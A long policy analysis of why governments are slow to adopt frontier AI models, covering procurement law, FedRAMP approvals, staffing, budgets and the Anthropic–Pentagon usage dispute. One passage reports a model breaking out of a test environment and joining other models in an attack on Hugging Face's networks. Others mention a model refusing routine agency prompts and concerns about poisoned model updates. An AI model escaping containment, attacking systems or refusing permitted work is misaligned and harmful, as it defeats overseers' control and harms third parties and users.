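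The NEH case shows why somebody might want to avoid such people. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved quickly to stop government employees "dragging their feet". Fox told McDonald that they were getting "pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was only a tactic to hurry him. Before the NEH awards a grant, outside experts, its own staff and a council of private citizens normally review the application. The law does not require the council's advice every time the agency ends a grant, but two DOGE staffers using a chatbot and a spreadsheet were a poor substitute for those reviewers.

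Friction is a flawed safeguard because it most slows the people who cannot waive the rules. The president and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can change or waive many of them, but the trade official cannot, and neither can a congressional auditor who wants to use a model to check the executive's figures. Whether a model would refuse an unlawful request depends on how its maker trained it and on what the contract allows, which was part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A long purchasing process doesn't reveal this. In the NEH case, a court ruling based on statutes and the constitution saved the grants after McDonald's objections had failed to. Fear of concentrated power is therefore a better reason to keep the duties Congress enacted, including those on competition and records, than to keep every form and sign-off that departments have added since.

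## The case that money, skills and old systems matter more than law

Some departments would struggle to get good advice from a frontier model even if Congress repealed half of procurement law. Their data sit in systems too old to connect to one, and they have few staff who can choose or test a model. People who stress these problems mostly accept that the law slows adoption, but they expect legal reform to achieve little by itself. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Sarah Munby, then the top official at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told MPs that unless government got talent, procurement and project funding right, it would "not see systemic change", however much AI it made.

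Munby lists procurement among the obstacles, as do most auditors who write about AI in government. They seldom say which obstacle is the biggest, so the claim that law matters less than money, skills and old systems is partly an interpretation of evidence that is less clear-cut.

### Data that a model cannot reach

Suppose the trade official wants a model to check her estimate of what the sanctions would cost US importers. The model needs shipment records. If they are in a modern database, a programmer can connect the model to it. An old system may not let outside software query it, and the one person who understood its file format may have retired. Somebody then has to export the records by hand, or the official has to ask her question without them.

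The most useful figures on old systems are British. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the MPs who examine public spending, cites DSIT's estimate that 28% of central government systems were "legacy" in 2024, meaning that the supplier no longer supported them, nobody could update them, or they were too expensive or risky to keep. The government had promised repair plans for the 72 highest-risk systems, but 21 still had no money for repairs. DSIT admitted that departments had too often spent repair money on something else. Old systems also make lock-in worse, because many run on a very small number of cloud providers and, the Cabinet Office told the committee, departments will find it hard to switch providers until they fix them.

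The committee reasoned that AI needs good data "to learn", which is true of a model that a department trains itself. A frontier model is already trained, so the trade official can paste in an unclassified draft without using an old database. Old systems are a serious obstacle when the advice depends on the department's own figures, but a minor one when she wants criticism of an argument.

### Staff who can buy and test a model

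The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, reading 44 contracts and agreements and interviewing the officials involved. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how a Department of Veterans Affairs team buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing between bidders because it had too little technical expertise. The federal disaster agency bought software that assesses damage from aerial photographs, but did not secure the rights it needed to share the results with state governments.

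A department that wants policy advice from an AI model needs somebody to write test questions in its own field, mark the answers, and repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model. The General Services Administration runs reliability tests on leading models, partly to see whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. A trade department can't learn from those tests whether a model understands sanctions.

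Governments find it hard to hire such people because they pay less than private employers. In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee reported that about half the posts advertised in the civil service's digital recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. Technical architects, who design how systems fit together, earned 35% less than in the private sector, or about £30,000 a year less. In the United States, according to the America First Policy Institute, the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned over $500,000. The institute is campaigning for higher pay, and its comparison overstates the problem for most departments, which need people to test models, not build them. It also complains that recruits often have to sell shares in technology companies and that hiring is slow, especially for posts that need a clearance. These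 problems may matter as much as pay.

Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal adverts for technical jobs since 2016, of which just under 3% mentioned AI skills. Agencies posted 318 of those AI adverts in 2024, but only 160 for full-time posts between the start of 2025 and Brookings's report in April 2026. Staff were also leaving. About 110,000 civilians left the Pentagon within a year and some 30,000 joined, a net loss of just over 10%, according to GAO findings reported by Defense One (2026). Brookings noted that new recruits are easier to dismiss during probation, which can last three years, and that many AI specialists had only just arrived, but it could not tell how many of these specialists had left.

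Staff shortages can also remove safeguards that nobody has repealed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October, recommended that the department address the shortage. The same month, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, said that his department no longer had the staff to keep a human in the loop for AI tasks. According to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, he wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and constant monitoring. An adviser at the customs agency, speaking at the same event, still wanted humans to check the work. People who defend the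 rules for the sake of accountability should probably worry about empty posts at least as much as about reform.

### Budgets fixed years ahead

US agencies start budgeting a year and a half before a fiscal year starts. An agency that began in April 2026 was planning for October 2027 to September 2028, so it had to guess what models would cost and what they could do up to two and a half years later.

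Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed for its purchasing report said they had trouble understanding AI costs. The Army turned down proposals to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Advice from a chatbot costs far less, but the bill can still be unpredictable if the supplier charges by use and staff use it more than expected.

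Pentagon officials also have to label money for research, procurement or maintenance. A company that sells access to a model does all three at once, because it keeps improving the model while customers use it. The America First Policy Institute argues that this mismatch can make it nearly impossible to license commercial software. That seems too strong, given how much commercial software the Pentagon already uses. The institute wants Congress to create a category of AI funding that officials don't have to label this way.

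Agencies can get more flexible money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which takes applications outside the normal budget cycle. It has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, including an $18.2 million State Department project to use generative AI in diplomacy. Applicants must write detailed plans covering several years and are generally expected to repay the money from savings or later budgets. Repayment works for a project that replaces an expensive computer system but is a poor fit for policy advice, since a better sanctions package may save importers a lot of money without saving the trade department any. Congress also let the fund's authorisation lapse for two months before renewing it.

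Many of these obstacles are themselves legal. Pay caps, ethics rules and limits on agency spending all come from statutes or regulations. People who say that money and skills matter more than law usually mean procurement, records and secrecy law, and they may well need Congress's help too.

### Managers who gain little from trying

A manager who approves a model that leaks a file or invents a court judgment may have to explain herself to a committee. If the model improves a hundred briefing papers, few people outside her team will notice, and the finance department may cut her budget to reflect the time saved. Refusing can therefore be sensible for her even when her department would benefit from the model.

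The evidence that managers behave this way comes mainly from interviews. Brookings spoke to current and former technologists from eight agencies and concluded that even talented staff may fall back on conventional methods when they doubt their leaders will support an experiment. It also suggested that the Trump administration had made staff more hesitant by linking AI to job cuts. In Britain, the think tank Reform complained to the Public Accounts Committee about a risk-averse attitude to sharing data, and DSIT agreed that the culture had to change. Nobody seems to have counted how often managers refuse a tool that the rules allow, so this part of the case is weaker than the parts about pay and old computers.

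### Promises that slipped

The committee asked DSIT to fix many of these problems. On 18 May 2026 Emran Mian, who had succeeded Munby, wrote to revise several deadlines. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary with extracts, lists the changes. DSIT postponed a way of measuring what old systems cost from January 2026 to the autumn because of the "time required to put sufficient resource in place". It also delayed until the autumn a scheme, due in January, to stop departments diverting repair money. Its framework for buying AI moved from January to September, and work on getting digital and purchasing skills onto departments' boards moved from June to December. Mian blamed staffing, reorganisation and the need to coordinate across government, and the summary mentions no legal obstacle.

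Three days later DSIT explained why it could not rank old systems across government by priority. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), the department's 2024 data were incomplete and out of date, and a system's severity score was a poor guide to how much inefficiency it caused. The 28% estimate is also for 2024, so it is probably best treated as rough.

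DSIT considered its work on the skills recommendation complete in May, but the committee wrote back in June to ask for more. Mian (2026) replied that digital, data and cyber staff made up about 5% of the civil service and that the government wanted 10% by 2030. DSIT had given the committee a figure of 5.4% in January 2025, so there is no sign of progress yet. Mian promised a workforce strategy and pay reform but also wrote, "We do not have clear AI demand forecasts", which makes it hard to know whether 10% would be enough.

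### How often officials name the law

The main British survey is in the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which 87 of 89 government bodies answered. Some 70% named difficulty in recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills as a barrier, and 62% named access to good data. But 67% named unclear legal liability, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, which is only two or three organisations fewer than named skills. Horton (2024) noted in *AI not widely used in government* that the answers date from autumn 2023. They also cover every kind of AI. Only 37% of the bodies had put any AI into use, so many of the others were describing obstacles they expected.

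US officials cited policy as an obstacle more often than any one kind of shortage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grouped the most common complaints from officials at 12 agencies that used or planned to use generative AI. Officials at ten agencies said that existing federal policy might not fit generative AI or "could present obstacles" to it. Eight agencies reported trouble getting technical resources such as computing power, seven lacked funding and six struggled to hire or train people. Three complained of delays while products waited for FedRAMP authorisation.

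GAO's grouping makes rules look like the bigger barrier because it treats policy as one category and splits capacity into three: technical resources, money and staff. GAO also named the agencies in each category, so the three can be recounted as one. Ten agencies reported at least one capacity problem, the same number that cited policy, and nine agencies reported both.

GAO's 2026 purchasing report cannot show whether money, skills and old systems matter more than law. All five agencies named a lack of experts, slow purchasing and unclear costs, but GAO had picked out the problems that most of them raised and then confirmed that all five shared them. Brookings drew partly on replies to a White House request for comments on regulatory reform, which would naturally attract answers about regulation. The replies named FedRAMP, authorisations to operate, the Federal Acquisition Regulation and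 the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which an agency may wait six to nine months for permission to survey members of the public who use a tool.

Across the audits, officials complain about law roughly as often as capacity. The audits do not show that law matters less, and the number of complaints is weak evidence of how much delay each problem causes.

### Telling a rule from a shortage

Officials may blame the law for delays caused by a lack of staff. An official who has waited eight months for an approval often does not know whether the requirements are too long or one reviewer is handling forty applications. She is likely to blame the rule either way, because the reviewer's email mentions it. The British complaint about legal liability is similarly ambiguous, since a body may call the law unclear when it has no lawyer who knows the subject. Burges Salmon's account supports this reading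 a little, because the bodies rated central help with understanding the law above help with skills, funding or data. According to HSToday's *GAO*, GAO found a similar problem with privacy, where agencies do not always have the tools and resources to protect personal information when they use AI. Such an agency might well tell an auditor that privacy law was the obstacle.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A form that takes a contracting officer three weeks delays an office with one officer much more than an office with ten. Dropping the form would free up the officer's time, and so would hiring a colleague. In such cases the rule and the shortage cause the delay together, so it is more useful to ask which is easier to change than which matters more.

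Better data could partly separate the effects of law from those of capacity. For every purchase and approval, agencies could record how many days the law required, how many days somebody worked on the file and how many days it sat untouched. Long idle periods would suggest a shortage of staff, while long working periods would suggest that the rule itself causes the delay. Researchers could also compare agencies that follow the same rules with different numbers of staff. Brookings has a crude version of this comparison, in which large agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses each in 2025, up from 114 the year before, while the average for small agencies rose from four to five. Large agencies have at least fifteen times as many employees, so the totals prove little, but the difference in growth suggests that capacity matters, though it could also reflect different work or better reporting.

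The staff cuts and rule changes of 2025 and 2026 allow a stronger test. Some offices lost far more of their reviewers than others, and if approvals slowed most in those offices, the shortage probably caused the delay. Agencies also adopted the shorter Federal Acquisition Regulation through their own deviations, so researchers could check whether purchases sped up afterwards in offices whose staffing had stayed the same. It may be hard to find enough of these offices, because the government was cutting staff and rules at almost the same time.

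## How long it takes to buy and approve a model

In US civilian agencies, most of the delay comes before a product's first approval. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, took more than eight months to get from the front of the approval queue to a certificate covering sensitive unclassified work. A new family of OpenAI models later reached federal customers one day after its public release. Few products have such complete public dates, and those that do come from big suppliers that the government was keen to use, so the ordinary wait is probably longer.

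### From budget to log-in

The trade official's department needs money before it can get her a model. Congress has to appropriate that money, so nobody in the executive branch can waive this step.

The department then needs a contract. Statute requires competition, but the department can order from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose prices and terms the General Services Administration (GSA) has already agreed. Since April 2025 GSA has also run OneGov, through which it negotiates temporary discounts for the whole government. Under OpenAI's first OneGov deal, each agency paid $1. Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that this price ended on 30 September 2026. Under the new deal, agencies pay for what they use, at half the usual price and with no minimum spend, and OpenAI waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month. Google's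 and Anthropic's deals were due to expire on the same day, and GSA had not announced renewals when Will wrote.

These discounts make buying quick, but they fit the budget calendar badly. Around April 2025, before the $1 deal existed, agencies began planning for the budget year that started in October 2026, so they could hardly have known that they would be paying by use when the deal ended. An agency whose staff rely on the tool may now get a bill it had not budgeted for, though the bill will probably be small if staff mostly ask about memos.

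Security approval comes next. FedRAMP approves a cloud service at a level that depends on how much harm a breach could do. Low is for the least sensitive information, Moderate covers much sensitive but unclassified work, and High is stricter still. Congress put FedRAMP into law through the FedRAMP Authorization Act. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said in a December 2025 open letter that the act and a White House memorandum gave the programme authority to set the processes agencies must follow (FedRAMP, 2025). FedRAMP can therefore change what evidence it asks suppliers for without going back to Congress.

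The agency then decides for itself whether to authorise the system. Its security staff read FedRAMP's evidence and decide who gets access, what the system will record and how to train users, and a senior official signs the authorisation to operate (ATO). Federal information security law makes the agency responsible for managing the risk, but much of the paperwork comes from the agency's own policies. Waterman wrote that most agencies had not met a legal requirement to update those policies, and he blamed FedRAMP for not giving them a clear starting point. Some agencies may still be demanding documents that the law no longer requires.

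Roll-out comes last, and no statute sets how long it should take. It can go wrong even after a model is approved. When the Pentagon launched its chatbot platform with a pop-up on staff computers reading "I want YOU to use AI", people in at least one senior army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

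### FedRAMP 20x and the queue for chatbots

Under FedRAMP's older process, called Rev5, a supplier needs an agency to sponsor it. The supplier describes in writing how its service meets a long catalogue of security controls, an outside assessor checks the claims, and FedRAMP reviews the package once the sponsor has authorised the service. Waterman said in December 2025 that his team was processing these packages in less than its 30-day target. That target doesn't cover preparing a package or finding a sponsor, which could take a company with no government customers much longer.

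FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, removes the need for a sponsor. It also replaces much of the written description with evidence that software collects and checks. For example, a supplier might provide the settings on its administrators' accounts instead of a document describing them, and keep providing them after approval. GSA said this had cut the process "from months to a few weeks" in a pilot.

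Automated evidence is probably better than a document for checking whether a setting is right today. It is less clear what replaces the sponsor, which had a reason to look closely because it intended to use the service. FedRAMP also planned to act as the assessor for its first AI products, a job it had never done. That would save suppliers time, but the office under pressure to approve the products quickly would also check them.

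On 12 August 2025 the council of agencies' chief information officers (CIOs) urgently asked FedRAMP to put AI services first. The criteria took effect six days later. FedRAMP (2025) limited the fast queue to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers, and set five conditions:

- The service has the features large organisations need, including single sign-on, automatic creation of accounts, different permissions for different roles, and live usage data.
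- It keeps customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from an agency's data leaves that agency's environment without permission.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the CIO Council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule.
- The supplier can meet the 20x requirements within two months of joining the queue.

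The demand condition favours products that are already popular. GSA admitted that the push would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects, so a small firm with a specialist tool for tracing shipments may have waited longer because OpenAI was given priority.

### ChatGPT Enterprise

ChatGPT Enterprise was the only product on FedRAMP's first list. OpenAI planned to get Low approval about 11 weeks later, by early November 2025. In December Waterman told his board that three AI services had met the criteria and would probably all get Low approval in January. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), published at the end of the year, still gave January as the date. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and the platform that lets agencies' own software call OpenAI's models had Moderate approval.

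That is 252 days after FedRAMP prioritized the product. Comparing this with the 11 weeks OpenAI had planned is a little unfair, because the company ended up with a higher level of approval, but the wait was still much longer than a few weeks.

The access lag is much longer because it is measured from public release. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise to companies in August 2023, 32 months before the Moderate approval. That figure overstates the delay caused by the approval process, because 20x did not exist for much of that time and OpenAI may not have been pushing hard for approval. Some agencies could also use a version of ChatGPT made for government, which got FedRAMP certification in January 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*.

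The wait also used up much of the discount period. An agency that waited for the Moderate approval had 156 days left at the $1 price, and it still had to make its own authorisation decision in that time.

### Later models on an approved service

FedRAMP certifies the cloud service, not each model that runs on it, so OpenAI can add a new model without repeating the certification. It uses change notices to expand the list of approved features. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026, and its spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that federal customers got them the next day. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got them in late July, two to three weeks after release. The department may have spent the extra time reviewing the models or simply switching them on.

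Agencies can also rent models through a cloud company, where the lag can vary a lot. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a separate cloud called GovCloud for government and regulated customers. On 24 August, AWS announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were available on GovCloud, 46 days after their public release (*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). By contrast, AWS put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on GovCloud on 1 September, the same day it offered the model to commercial customers (AWS, 2026). Anthropic's own government service had the model by 9 September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

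Agencies may not be permitted to use a model that is available on a government cloud. AWS announced FedRAMP High approval for OpenAI's GPT models separately from their availability, in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology and to finish doing so by the end of September, so the same-day release of Claude would not have helped officials in agencies that complied.

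Adding models this quickly leaves departments less time to examine them. That summer GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, broke out of a test environment and took part with other OpenAI models in an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Federal customers had access to Sol anyway. Waterman said on 23 July that he did not want companies that were careless about security "in the federal marketplace". The FedRAMP certificate mainly covers whether OpenAI protects agencies' data, and the attack doesn't show that it fails to. But a department that wants to examine a new model before it replaces the old one will have to wait longer to use it.

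Measuring the delay from public release also leaves out any time when the public was waiting too. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI first released the model under restrictions in late June. OpenAI opened it to everyone about two weeks later, after the Trump administration gave its approval, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The restricted release included "engagement with the U.S. government", so some officials, though not most, probably had access before the public.

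### The Pentagon's record against its target

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform for unclassified work, on 9 December 2025. At launch, Google's Gemini was the only model family available, according to the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). A month later, Hegseth set his 30-day target for new models. The Department of War memorandum said the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

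The Pentagon missed the 30-day target with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) quotes Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, as saying that GenAI.mil users were getting the model "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers. The Pentagon announced the addition on 27 April, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026). Users had already been trying the model in preview for several weeks, so the Pentagon may have come close to meeting the target for them.

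ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February. Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026) reported that a company official had promised in June to launch in "early July". ChatGPT went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement, with GPT-5.4. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that a person familiar with OpenAI's work had promised GPT-5.6 Terra soon. By then GPT-5.6 had been public for 53 days, and Terra is a lower tier than Sol.

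By then, health department staff had been using Sol for about a month, though their department had no 30-day target. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GenAI.mil has to meet Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's strictest standard for unclassified data.

Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, also arrived on 31 August. Pentagon leaders had promised it for "early 2026", according to a report carried by JTNC, a military networking centre. Anthropic's Claude was still missing from the platform. Pentagon staff could use Gemini throughout, and 1.7 million of the department's three million people were using the platform by the end of August. But many staff lacked the newest model or a choice between suppliers.

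### Turning lag into capability

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks AI progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Multiplying a lag in years by 14 gives a rough estimate of how many points the best score rose while government users waited.

| Model | Government route | Public release | Available | Access lag | Index points |
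|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AWS GovCloud | 1 September | 1 September | None | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT Enterprise | 9 July | 10 July | 1 day | Under 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | Health department staff | 9 July | Late July | 2–3 weeks | 0.5–0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | AWS GovCloud | 9 July | 24 August | 46 days | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GenAI.mil | 9 July | Not by 31 August | At least 53 days | At least 2.0 |
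| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GenAI.mil | February | Late April | About 8 weeks | 2.1 |

Two points is a small difference. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143, and its o3, released four months later, scored about 147. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that range is more than three times the largest lag in the table.

The 252-day wait for approval of ChatGPT Enterprise converts to 9.7 points on the index, nearly the difference between o1 and Gemini 3 Pro. That gap closed as soon as agencies could log in, because they got GPT-5.5 rather than the models of August 2025. Until then, an agency that depended on this approval went eight months without ChatGPT Enterprise. The index can't measure how much that hurt the agency, which depends on whether it had another model.

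The conversion has other limits. New models arrive in jumps, so a 50-day lag means no loss if no better model comes out in that time and a loss of several points if one does. The rate also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI got about 15 points a year when it counted from April 2024, which would make the ChatGPT figure 10.4. Epoch AI built the index from nearly 40 benchmarks, and nobody has shown that a two-point gain produces a noticeably better memo on sanctions.

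Vaintrob's argument about a widening gap assumes faster-than-linear progress. On this index, progress has been roughly linear since September 2024, so an agency that is always eight weeks behind would stay about two points behind. The gap could still widen if a point is worth more at the top of the scale than at the bottom, but the index doesn't establish whether it is.

### What caused the delay

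Competition law seems to have caused very little of the delay. ChatGPT Enterprise was already on the Multiple Award Schedule when FedRAMP listed it, so all 252 days came after agencies had a lawful way to buy it. The Department of War dates the Pentagon's partnership with OpenAI to 2025, so that contract was also in place before work on a military ChatGPT began. A supplier outside the Schedule would have a harder time, but these cases don't show how much harder.

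Security approval accounts for nearly all of the ChatGPT Enterprise delay, but legal requirements do not explain most of it. If a legally required assessment that goes smoothly takes roughly the 11 weeks OpenAI planned for, it accounts for under a third of the 252 days. The true share is probably higher, since Moderate approval requires more than Low.

Several things could explain the rest. A government shutdown left a long gap between meetings of FedRAMP's board, and Waterman had a heart attack the day before the last meeting, though he did not say that either had held up the AI approvals. FedRAMP also didn't begin piloting its Moderate process until December 2025 and expected the pilot to run until the end of March, so OpenAI could hardly have got Moderate approval through 20x much sooner. OpenAI's own work included putting FedRAMP's security indicators in place and collecting the evidence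 for them. The public dates don't show how long each of these took.

The effect of staffing is harder to see. The best clue is GSA's warning that putting chatbots first would slow FedRAMP's other projects. This suggests the programme had too few people to do both, in which case more reviewers would have helped as much as a shorter process.

At the Pentagon, the delay seems to come more from engineering. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official called preparing a model for GenAI.mil "arduous". Staff had to find computing capacity, build an environment separate from the commercial ChatGPT and keep track of users' different security conditions. The Defense Information Systems Agency built the environment while the National Security Agency looked for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

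Much of this probably comes from department policy, not statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could in principle have waived some of it. Either the board chose not to, or there was little to waive because somebody still had to find the computers and build the system. This is some evidence that removing rules would not be enough to meet the target.

The way a supplier builds its government service may also affect approval time. Dahut said that Google gets new models accredited faster because it runs its government service on its commercial cloud and separates it with software, while competitors use separate data centres. But she was selling the product, and comparing Google's speed with OpenAI's on GenAI.mil is misleading because Google was upgrading a model family already there, while OpenAI was launching there for the first time. A fairer test will be how quickly OpenAI's next models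 reach the platform.

Claude was left out because of a dispute over how the Pentagon could use it, and a faster ATO would have made no difference. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract alongside OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, and officials had said in December that Claude would join GenAI.mil, but the dispute ended that plan. A federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic was unlawful, but a few days later the department launched ChatGPT and Grok without Claude.

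## Who decides what a purchased model may be used for

The dispute that kept Claude off GenAI.mil was about using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that work without human control. An official who wants advice on sanctions needs neither, but the dispute still affected such officials because several civilian departments cut off Claude within days of the talks failing. It tested whether a government can buy a model without letting the supplier limit how the model is used, and whether a supplier can refuse some uses and keep the customer.

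### Limits that existed only on paper

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the agencies was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always banned the two disputed uses.

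Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those bans. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or switch it off once the model was running on the department's systems. If officials had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a contractor or a newspaper.

A model can also refuse requests that the contract allows, because of how its maker trained it or what safeguards run alongside it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An "any lawful use" term would not have fixed it, because such a term permits requests without changing how the model responds to them. Officials who want advice on diseases, weapons or hacking are more likely to be hindered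 by refusals like these than by a ban on autonomous weapons.

### How the talks failed

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Agencies can often lawfully collect scattered facts about a person, and a model can assemble them into a much more intrusive profile. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

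Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought a supplier should not constrain the military beyond what the law requires. He says Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, it is the department's best point, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, similarly objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

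Defenders of "any lawful use" can also argue that elected officials, unlike Anthropic's executives, are accountable to voters for military decisions, and that Congress can change surveillance law if it is out of date. But the contract term lets the department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and when a programme is secret it may be years before a court or Congress can disagree with them. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a statute, but it can take effect sooner.

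On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

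Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. His department completed the paperwork on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

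### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of Title 10, because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the government had issued only one order under the 2018 Act before the one against Anthropic, and it was against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis AG. Challenges under the Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

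| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Reach against Anthropic | Purchases for national security systems | Defense Department contracts |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
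| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing undecided |

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that the section did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

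The department had skipped safeguards too. The statute requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the record did not show which measures he had considered. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company he was assessing. His memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

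The department's account of the danger also changed. In mid-March Michael said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the department later argued that Anthropic could supply a "poisoned" new version. Cloud providers and the department test each version before use, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. The worry is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

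Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A model can refuse a task mid-operation without its maker doing anything, much as Claude did at the CDC, so this concern does not quite contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic has no off switch. But if such refusals are the danger, better testing or different training would address it more directly than a blacklist.

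The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a hostile motive. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented because she read the Act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

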